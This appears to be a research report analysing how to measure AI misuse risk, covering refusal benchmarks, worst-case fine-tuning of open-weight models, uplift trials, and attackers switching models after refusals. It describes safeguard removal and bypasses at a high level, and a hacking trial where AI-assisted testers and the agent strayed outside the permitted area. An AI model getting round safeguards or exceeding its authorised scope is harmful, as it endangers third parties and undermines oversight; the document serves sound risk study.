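Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark covers many more models. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorist activity. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses included a warning that the request was dangerous but still answered it. Counting every warning as a refusal would have misclassified these responses. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help.

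Whether a model was open or closed did not predict its behaviour well. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest. Two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. For requests with identical technical content, compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the stated purpose. A refusal rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, so comparing rates from different tests is seldom informative.

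The pilot allowed only one question per conversation, so its organisers consider the results a minimum. That is right for compliance, because a persistent user would get more answers. But the results are not a minimum for harm, because the benchmark counts an answer as uplift if it goes beyond what a web search would provide, without checking whether a person could use it.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested by modifying the models. People have also bypassed the safeguards of closed models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers of closed models can repair a weakness after finding it.

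### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If an operator can remove a model's refusals, a developer who wants to know the risk of releasing it should test it without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could modify an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

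Testers compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually not by much. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Retraining hardly improved its hacking. Like o3, it failed on every simulated network unless the testers gave it hints.

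OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". In biology, a model rated "High" would give novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or hacking either, even after retraining.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but its researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This weakness makes the study's conclusion safer. SecureBio, a nonprofit, also ran outside biology tests, in which the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

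The study was a sensible estimate of marginal risk in August 2025, but marginal risk depends on which other models exist, and all four comparison models are now out of date. Anyone who wants an open-weight model for hacking today can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the marginal risk from gpt-oss has probably fallen since its release. A developer releasing a model now would have to compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, because finding it no more dangerous than o3 would not show whether it added to the risk from those models.

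Updating the comparison set creates a different problem, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten models come out in turn, each making attackers 5% more successful than the one before. Every developer could say that its release added little, but together the ten would make attackers 63% more successful. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

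The wording of the conclusion also changed slightly. The 2025 version says the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The version Wallace and colleagues (2026) presented at a machine-learning conference says the results suggest that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. This inference is plausible, since a model that adds little capability should add little harm. But the study measured only what the model could do, and nobody in it attempted anything harmful.

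### What people achieve with a model's help

The largest published trial of uplift in a biology laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no significant effect on its main measure. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested how much the models could help novices, not whether safeguards would have blocked that help.

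| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help, although people often remember such results that way. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could not have detected a moderate effect. Its confidence interval runs from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. The difference in growing cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a dramatic effect, but it does little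 to rule out a modest one.

The trial also shows why test scores can't be used to measure uplift. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices who could consult models of that generation struggled with the lab work. They had trouble getting accurate answers for the harder tasks, and both the novices with model access and those without it rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

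The effect looks much larger in tests done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice questions, and the models scored better alone than with a novice using them. When a model can answer the questions by itself, the test mainly measures the model's ability, whereas laboratory work still requires someone to do it by hand.

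Hacking also takes place on a screen, and *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from AI in a trial where 40 people spent eight hours testing the security of identical practice networks. The researchers paired participants by experience in penetration testing and randomly gave one of each pair an AI agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The trial wasn't specifically of novices, so it can't show how much a complete beginner would gain.

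| Result | Without AI | With AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for flaws found | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found a flaw in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The agent on its own outscored the average person using AI, but unlike most of those people, it never got into the internal network. A test of the model alone would therefore have overrated it on score and missed much of its danger on network access. Someone without AI got the highest individual score, 158, so the model did not make skill irrelevant.

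Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it could do authorised security work without frequent safety interruptions. Their trial therefore supports the claim that a permissive model helps professionals, but the same help would be valuable to a criminal. No group in the trial used a different model, so the result shows only the benefit of using AI over using none. It does not show the marginal risk of a new release, which depends on how much better that release is than the models people already have.

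AI may well help hackers more than it helps would-be bioterrorists, since an agent can run commands but can't handle a pipette. But the hacking trial used a model more than a year newer than those in the laboratory trial, so some of the difference in results may come from progress in AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months, and says that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate real effects.

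### From test results to harm

No trial can ethically measure the last two links, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expect other obstacles to offset much of the effect. Their estimate is informed opinion, and there are no past outbreaks of this kind to check it against.

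Refusal rates are an even less direct measure of harm, because they cover only one of the steps that lead to it. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each of two models (the figures are invented). The first model refuses 90% of them but raises the success rate of the people it helps from 1% to 11%. The second refuses nobody but raises success only from 1% to 1.5%. If the people the first model refuses give up, it causes ten extra successful attacks, while the second causes only five. If an update then lets the second model raise success to 3%, it will cause 20 extra successful attacks, even though its refusal rate hasn't changed.

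This is why complete compliance matters more in Kimi K3.1 Pro than in older open-weight models, and why a strict model can still be dangerous if it is very capable and some attackers get past its refusals.

A lack of known incidents does not refute a test's finding that a model could help with an attack. Perhaps nobody has tried to use the model for one, or the attempts failed or went unnoticed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public only since November, so there has been little time for incidents to occur and come to light.

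Test results can also help explain why damage hasn't risen over a long period. If tests show that a model is capable, complies with harmful requests and gives people real uplift, then either few people are trying to misuse it or defences are stopping them. The difference matters because good defences can hold against many attackers, whereas a shortage of attackers could end as soon as one capable group takes an interest.

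## Does blocking misuse on one model prevent it or move it to another?

When Claude refuses to help a criminal, the criminal may give up or finish the job with another model. A safeguard prevents less harm when blocked users move to another model or tool, which is called displacement. Displacement also weakens the case against releasing a model's weights. If criminals already have something as good, the release adds little marginal risk, which is the harm beyond what people could already do.

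### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for anyone who wants to show that open models add risk. They worked through two threats themselves:

| Step | Searching for software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
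| Existing risk without open models | Hackers have long had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images |
| Evidence of added risk | None known in early 2024 | Models tuned to depict a particular person, with documented victims |
| Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on ordinary devices |
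| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

They rated the marginal risk as low for the first threat, hacking, and considerable for the second. The hacking rating is now out of date, because investigators have since documented attackers using open-weight models against real targets. It also relied on the assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools than attackers, and critics of strict safeguards cite Hugging Face as a case where they didn't.

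Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, one for each common kind of misuse. Only one, a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues, completed all six steps. It established a baseline (less than 1% of the material on the forums was photorealistic and computer-generated) and traced most of the computer-generated images to the openly available Stable Diffusion models. The studies of voice-cloning scams and non-consensual sexual images gave partial evidence of marginal risk, and those on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons gave none. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it can't by itself show that open models add risk.

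Later work has filled some of these gaps. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet, which the biology study had not done, but it used closed models. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models. For hacking, the trial by Yu and colleagues measured how much an open-weight agent helps people, but not how much a blocked user loses by switching to one. The disinformation study did not test whether anyone believed the content. OpenAI and Anthropic now estimate how far campaigns spread, which partly fills that gap. None of this work covers phishing or voice cloning.

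As its designers state, the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, so a finding of considerable marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

### How much blocked harm happens anyway

Suppose a safeguard blocks requests that would have led to B units of harm. A share s of the blocked users switch to a substitute, which lets them do a fraction q of the harm they would have done with the original model. Then

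harm prevented = B × (1 − s × q).

The product s × q is the share of the blocked harm that happens anyway. It plays the same role as r in the earlier formula for bans, where s had a different meaning. The next table uses invented figures, with B set at 100 and the loss to legitimate users from the safeguard assumed to be equivalent to 30 units.

| s | q | Harm that happens anyway | Harm prevented | Worth the cost? |
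|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | 55 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 54 | 46 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 | 19 | No |

A supporter of safeguards who believes the first row and a critic who believes the last can agree on the formula, the amount blocked and the burden on legitimate users, and disagree only about s and q.

The formula works only if s is the share of the harm that switches, which can differ greatly from the share of users who switch. Suppose the blocked users are 90 novices, who would have caused 10 units of harm in total, and 10 experts, who would have caused 90. Every novice gives up, and every expert switches to a substitute with q at 0.9. Only a tenth of the users switched, so using that share as s gives 91 units prevented. The block actually prevents 19 units, which is the novices' 10 plus a tenth of the experts' 90.

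A similar split is probably common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but highly motivated users are a concern. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models also take a lot of computing power and expertise, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the risk from them mainly to well-resourced attackers.

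The value of q depends on the task. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months in hacking, so q is close to 1 for a job that last year's models could already do and close to 0 for a job that only the newest closed model can do. It can also exceed 1, because a provider that let a user carry on might have noticed the abuse and banned the account, whereas nobody monitors a model on the user's own machine. With s at 0.9 and q at 1.2, blocking would add 8 units of harm.

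The same formula gives the marginal risk of a release. If a new open-weight model raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 while s stays at 0.6, the closed model's safeguard prevents 46 units instead of 70, so the release adds 24 units. If an equally good open-weight model was already available, q doesn't change and the release adds almost no risk.

### Attackers who switched

The most direct evidence of switching comes from Unit 42's case of a hacker who ran automated attacks with DeepSeek. OpenAI's models had refused the hacker's requests, and OpenAI had disabled an account it believes was the hacker's. The hacker's AI agent accidentally exposed files showing tools set up for seven model families: Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Unit 42 thinks the Western providers' controls probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model.

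That is plausible, but Unit 42 also says that the hacker's light use of several tools is consistent with comparing products. The surviving Claude history has ten entries, mostly connection tests, and shows no sign that Claude refused anything. The hacker also reached DeepSeek through the company's own service, so this move from a strict host to a lax one could have happened even if DeepSeek had never released its weights.

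The DeepSeek-run attacks fully compromised nobody because of how the targets had configured their systems. A closed model might have failed there too, so this result doesn't show that q is zero. The hacker did all the confirmed damage, including data theft from three organisations, by hand. Manual work is also a substitute for the model, and no safeguard on a model can block it.

The operator in Acronis's BOSSAI investigation is better evidence about q, because that operator switched to local models after being driven away by refusals, and those models worked visibly worse. One attacker in Cisco Talos's logs switched models after a refusal and still copied an app's user database. The two cases support different values of q, and neither shows how many other blocked users gave up.

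Many reports of "switching" describe people who used several models from the start. In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had asked ChatGPT about using DeepSeek to automate more of their phishing and malware work. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that Anthropic had recently flagged a group that OpenAI had previously disrupted. It isn't clear whether that group moved to Claude because of the ban or had been using both. The distinction hardly matters for estimating s, because someone who already has a second model set up loses very little when the first one refuses.

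Providers of closed models can partly counter displacement between their models by warning one another. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign on Claude after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. When the substitute runs on the user's own machines, there is no provider to warn. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further engineering work but not the surveillance.

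Nobody can estimate s from these cases, because users who give up leave no record and, as Casper and colleagues note, the real-world use of open-weight models is hard to track.

### Attackers who stayed

Many people keep using closed models despite the blocks. One man in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories for a political campaign. Small open-weight models can write that kind of material, so he probably didn't stay for Claude's abilities. An Iranian operator also kept using Claude, which refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests but still helped the operator build spying software. The group that failed to reach an unreleased Claude model tried more than a dozen routes.

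One reason attackers stay with closed models is that the blocks are often weak. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, notes that the hacker in the OALABS logs met very little resistance from Claude or Codex. He had no need to switch, so his continued use of closed models is little evidence of what he would have done if Claude had refused him firmly. The same is true of anyone else who got past the filters.

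Hosted models are also convenient. Transmit Security attributes their popularity among criminals to easy access and because they require no infrastructure of the user's own. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, although smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b can run on a single high-end chip.

Criminals also pay for stolen access to closed models, which suggests that free open-weight models do not serve them as well. The price does not reflect quality alone, though, because a stolen key also provides computing power and helps hide the user's identity.

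The security company BI.ZONE studied more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and reports in *Dark AI* (2026) that over 77% concerned getting round the restrictions on public models. This suggests that many criminals would rather bypass a model's safeguards than switch to another model. But BI.ZONE counts DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, among the releases that prompted the discussion, so the figure doesn't measure how many criminals stay with closed models.

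Uren thinks both s and q are now high. He argues that the OALABS hacker could get the same level of automation by running Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, because everyday hacking no longer needs the best models. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". His claim about q is a prediction, since he doesn't report anyone repeating the hacker's attacks with Qwen, but it is a reasonable one for simple break-ins.

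In the same newsletter, Uren makes a good case that shutting down criminal services is worthwhile even when criminals move to another one, because each move takes them time and effort. Police have repeatedly shut down services that distribute malware, and several came back within three to six months. Criminals also moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys, which police took down in November 2025. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. If he is right about malware services, the same should be true of banning AI accounts, at least while the substitute is another service that someone can shut down. The argument doesn't apply to a downloaded model, because the criminal has to set it up only once.

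### When each release adds only a little

The main objection to marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues foresaw, is that small additions can build up into a large total. With s still at 0.6, eight open-weight releases could raise q from 0.5 to 0.9 in equal steps. Each would add only 3 units of harm, but together they would add 24, the same as one release that raised q by the full amount.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline compares a model with a world that lacks modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous models are released. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong,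 adds that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release by advancing at the same pace in smaller steps.

Competition can speed this up. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. In the formula, the competitor's release raises q, so the company's own safeguard prevents less misuse. But if the company then loosens its safeguard, it raises q for the remaining strict providers, who can use the same reason to loosen theirs. Each company could be right about the effect of its own decision, and together they could still leave everybody worse off than if they had all stayed strict.

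Defenders of marginal risk can reply that it is the right measure of what a single decision changes. In the example, the eighth release brings the total to 24 units above the original baseline, but withholding it would avoid only 3, because the other seven models are already out. A developer that held back alone would give up all the benefits of its release for that small reduction in risk. The increases also don't necessarily add up to rising danger, because defences change too. Kapoor and colleagues' framework accounts for changing defences in its fifth step and allows comparisons with older technology such as web search, so using it doesn't require a rising baseline.

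The reply successfully defends the measure, but small increases in risk can still add up. A limit on the total has to bind every developer and apply before the last increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares AI companies' practice with a version of such a limit in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. That rule prevents the gradual rise in total risk that can come from repeatedly allowing "only a little more."

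*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that nobody should justify an open-weight release only by comparing it with the previous one, because developers can't take back released weights. It calls that approach a "slippery slope". In the example, a regulator who noticed the problem after the eighth release could stop the ninth, but q would stay at 0.9 until defences improved.

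## Which studies could test the general claims?

The harm a safeguard prevents depends on how many blocked users switch to another model and how much they lose by switching. Nobody has measured either properly, so supporters and critics of safeguards can each assume the values that suit them. Better studies could narrow the disagreement, but no single design can test all four general claims: that safeguards on closed models prevent harm, that these safeguards obstruct legitimate users, that releasing weights raises total harm, and that releasing weights helps defenders.

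### A randomised trial for incident responders

The two claims about defenders are the easiest to test, because researchers can simulate a break-in without harming anyone. They would recruit professional incident responders and randomly assign each to a strict hosted model (such as Claude Fable 5.2 on an ordinary account), a trusted-access model (such as Claude Mythos 5.2) or an open-weight model that the responder runs. Everyone would investigate the same simulated break-in. The files would have to contain realistic attack commands and malicious code, because these set off the classifiers. The researchers would record how long each person took to find all the stolen credentials and how many people failed to find them all by a deadline.

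Without random assignment, the comparison would unfairly favor the open-weight model, because teams that already run their own models probably have more skill and better hardware.

Such a trial has to be large if the differences are modest. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

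| Failure rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 40% | 78 |
| 10% and 40% | 29 |

Three groups of 290 would require 870 responders. Comparing every pair of groups means three comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for this requires about 390 people per group. Yu and colleagues' hacking trial had 40 people in total. Measuring time would require fewer people than counting failures. If people's times have a standard deviation of two hours and the set-ups differ by one hour on average, 63 people per group are enough.

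The main threat to validity is that the groups would differ in more than strictness. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a test by the security company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks. Claude Opus solved 35 when Graphistry ran it inside its own investigation software, and the choice of software can change the outcome. If responders with an open-weight model finished first, the cause could be fewer refusals, a better model or better tools.

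Researchers could address much of this by giving every group the same software and adding a fourth group that uses the open-weight model behind a strict filter. Comparing Fable with Mythos would then show what users lose when one model is restricted, and comparing the two open-weight groups would show the same for another model. Comparing Mythos with the unfiltered open-weight model would show whether trusted access serves defenders as well as open weights do.

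The results also depend on when timing starts. A team that already has a self-hosted model running when the break-in begins, or a trusted-access account approved weeks earlier, is well prepared, but many victims have neither. Having some participants set up the model during the exercise would show how much the preparation helps.

Anthropic or OpenAI would have to approve participants for trusted access and leave its classifiers unchanged during the trial. The company shouldn't know which ordinary accounts belong to participants, since it could treat those accounts more leniently. Security companies would have to lend hundreds of staff for a day, which may be the hardest part.

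Anthropic could run a cheaper trial on its own waiting list. Demand has pushed decisions on Red Team Access beyond the two-week target, so the company could randomise the order in which it approves eligible applicants. The average wait would stay the same, and researchers could compare how many flaws the early and late groups fixed while the late group was still waiting. Those still waiting would use other models, so the trial would measure how much trusted access adds to what defenders can already get.

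### Ethical limits on an attacker version

A study could have professional penetration testers attack isolated practice networks. One group would use an unrestricted closed model. Another would start with the restricted version of that model and could switch to any open-weight model once it refused. This is the closest acceptable substitute for giving half of a group of criminals an unrestricted model and counting the victims, which would be unethical.

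This design would give a decent estimate of q, the fraction of the original harm that a blocked user can still do with a substitute. If testers compromised ten systems on average with the unrestricted model and six after switching, q would be 0.6 for that task. The design would be of little use for estimating s, the share of harm that moves to a substitute when a safeguard blocks it, because nearly all testers who are paid to finish the job will switch, whereas some criminals give up.

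Even a practice attack can go beyond its intended targets. Most of the people who had AI in Yu and colleagues' trial strayed outside the permitted area, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test environment. The practice network therefore must have no route to real systems, and someone with the authority to stop the agents should watch them. Researchers should withhold working attack methods from publication. They also have good reason to recruit only experienced testers, because a trial that teaches novices to break into networks may produce a few capable criminals. But the trial would then miss novices, whom a model may help most. In biology, volunteers can work only on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

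A provider could get far more precise results by randomly loosening its classifiers for some ordinary users, but this would also help real attackers. A defensible version would vary the classifiers only within the safety margin, where requests are probably benign.

### Natural experiments

A natural experiment uses a real change made for reasons unrelated to the study. The simplest analysis compares outcomes before and after the change, but it goes wrong whenever something else changes in the same period. A difference-in-differences study also follows a group that the change did not affect, and subtracts that group's change in outcomes from the affected group's.

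Suppose security teams that lose access to a model go from spending 10 hours per incident to 13, while similar teams that never used it go from 11 to 12 (invented figures). Researchers who compared only the first group before and after would attribute all three extra hours to the loss. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the second group's change, which gives (13 − 10) − (12 − 11) = 2 hours. This estimate is correct only if both groups' hours would have changed equally without the loss. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups' hours rose and fell by similar amounts before the loss.

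### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US directive arrives, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.ai announces GLM-5.2 and offers it to subscribers |
| By 16 June | GLM-5.2's weights are public |
| Late June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6, to approved customers only |
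| 26 June | The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government suspended access to it, which is far too short a baseline for checking whether two groups were following the same trend. In other respects the case looks ideal, because the government removed the model overnight for reasons unrelated to how well any user was doing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm, so nobody had time to prepare.

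Other changes also happened during the suspension. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) dates Z.ai's announcement to late on 13 June, one day after Fable disappeared, and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) covers the release of the weights three days later. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 also followed a government request. A rise in GLM-5.2's popularity in late June therefore wouldn't show whether people were replacing Fable or just trying a new model.

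The suspension also took the model away from both attackers and defenders, while Anthropic's other models stayed available. Researchers can therefore use it to study how much access to one very strong closed model matters, but not whether safeguards work, because the strict Fable and the more permissive Mythos became unavailable at the same time.

Some organisations regained access before others, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 first, and Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month. If the 100 came from those 200, about 100 others were still waiting. But the government chose organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which probably differ from the rest in how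 often they are attacked and how well they respond. Within five days everyone could use Fable again, although some partners waited longer for Mythos.

The episode is probably best used to study displacement among ordinary users. OpenRouter, the model marketplace, could check whether accounts that had used Fable between 9 and 12 June took up GLM-5.2 faster than accounts that had used other models. Excitement about a new release would affect both groups, so the difference would be a fair estimate of how many people switched because of the suspension. Most of them would be programmers, and criminals might behave differently.

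The new classifier flags more harmless requests, so it may also have caused some of Fable's refusals in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic deployed it under government pressure on 1 July, and Hugging Face's team was using Claude about two weeks later. The classifier wouldn't explain why Opus refused too.

### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not release the weights until 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Of the three candidates, only this one bears directly on whether releasing weights raises total harm.

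The test's value depends on who could use GLM-5.3 during those two weeks, and the accounts differ. Axios described a programme that gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a price for API use. If anyone could already pay to use the model, the release on 28 August only let people run it without oversight, which would make it an unusually clean test of openness. If only partners had access, the release also changed the number of users.

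Researchers could compare intrusions that require writing an exploit with intrusions that use stolen passwords. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score at writing exploits, but it should matter less in the second kind. If only exploit-based intrusions increased, that would suggest GLM-5.3 contributed. But the increase could also come from closed models, which were improving at the same task, or from Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model that was only weeks old.

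Hardware requirements also make the date less precise. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, so any increase in attacks would probably have been gradual. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently before those of the main model, and attackers with modest hardware may have started with it.

Defences were changing as well. On the day it announced the delay, Z.ai opened a site disclosing more than 2,400 flaws that it claims its models found, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Three days later, OpenAI's president publicly warned about models like GLM-5.3. These efforts could have prevented attacks, and the publicity could have led investigators to suspect AI more often. A count of disclosed flaws would be a particularly bad outcome measure, because Z.ai's own disclosures would raise it.

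With so much else happening at the same time, a two-week delay can't support a firm conclusion. A developer could make the next delay much more informative by announcing the release date in advance, so that researchers have time to start measuring. Z.ai, the hosts that run its models and several incident-response companies would all have to share data.

### xAI's limits on Grok

xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users on 8 or 9 January 2026 and announced filters against undressing real people on 14 January. By mid-January, images of people in minimal clothing had become much rarer. This is the best candidate for testing whether safeguards on a closed model prevent harm, because the abuse was common, public and easy to count within days.

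The two restrictions came less than a week apart, and the fad might have faded without either. Researchers can separate the effects of the restrictions by following users who were already paying, since the paywall did not reduce their access. They would compare these users' requests for sexualised edits with their requests for other edits, before and after 14 January, because a general loss of interest in Grok would reduce both.

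Counting the requests separately from the images would also help. People asked for the edits in public replies, so outsiders can see many of the requests that Grok refused. If users kept asking and Grok stopped complying, the filter caused the drop in images. If users stopped asking, they may have lost interest, or the bad publicity may have frightened them.

Grok's own app would be a poor comparison group, even though X's limits barely affected it, because users blocked on X could move there. The researchers should instead measure use of the app, and of other image generators, as an outcome. If sexualised images rose on the app by half as much as they fell on X, the net reduction would be only half the drop on X. xAI would have to supply the app's figures, and a regulator might have to demand them, since X has already blocked one nonprofit's research.

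Some less famous changes would make better experiments on over-refusal. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on Fable 5 without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Researchers could compare how often biologists and programmers finished their work before and after that date. The looser cybersecurity safeguards of September are much harder to study because, according to Axios, they arrived with a new model and a price cut.

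### Comparing intrusions with lawful work

Incident counts lack a reliable denominator, but a case-control study doesn't need one. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases. They take people who have the disease and similar people who don't, then compare how many in each group were exposed to a suspected cause.

The cases would be intrusions in which investigators identified the attacker's model, and the controls would be authorised penetration tests on similar targets in the same months. Suppose attackers used open-weight models in 80 of 200 intrusions and testers used them in 40 of 200 tests.

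| | Open-weight model | Other model | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Legitimate jobs | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |

Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 2.7. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval is about 1.7 to 4.2, so the association would be fairly secure.

An odds ratio of 2.7 would still not show that open weights cause intrusions. People who plan a crime have a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors, and they might have committed the same crime with another one. Using professional testers as controls could also inflate the figure, because they can get trusted access to closed models and most criminals can't. If investigators had misidentified the model in 30 of the 80 open-weight cases, correcting those errors would lower the odds ratio to 1.3.

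A useful variant would compare successful intrusions with failed ones. Both groups would be attackers, so they would not differ in intent, although skilled attackers may still prefer particular models. Both versions of the study would need incident-response companies to share case files in confidence, and the first would also need penetration-testing firms to report which models they used.

### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

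Researchers can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many misuse incidents are missing from both of two lists. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 12 appear on both. The first list then includes 12/80, or 15%, of the incidents on the second. If it also includes 15% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.15 = 800, although the two lists together contain only 188. Allowing for chance alone, the estimate ranges from about 400 to 1,100.

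The estimate assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Large attacks tend to reach every list, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Copying between lists has the same effect. If the compilers of the second list copied six of the shared incidents from the first, they found only 74 on their own, six of which are also on the first list, and the estimate rises to 120 × 74 / 6 = 1,480. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would therefore be a mistake, since both depend mostly on the news.

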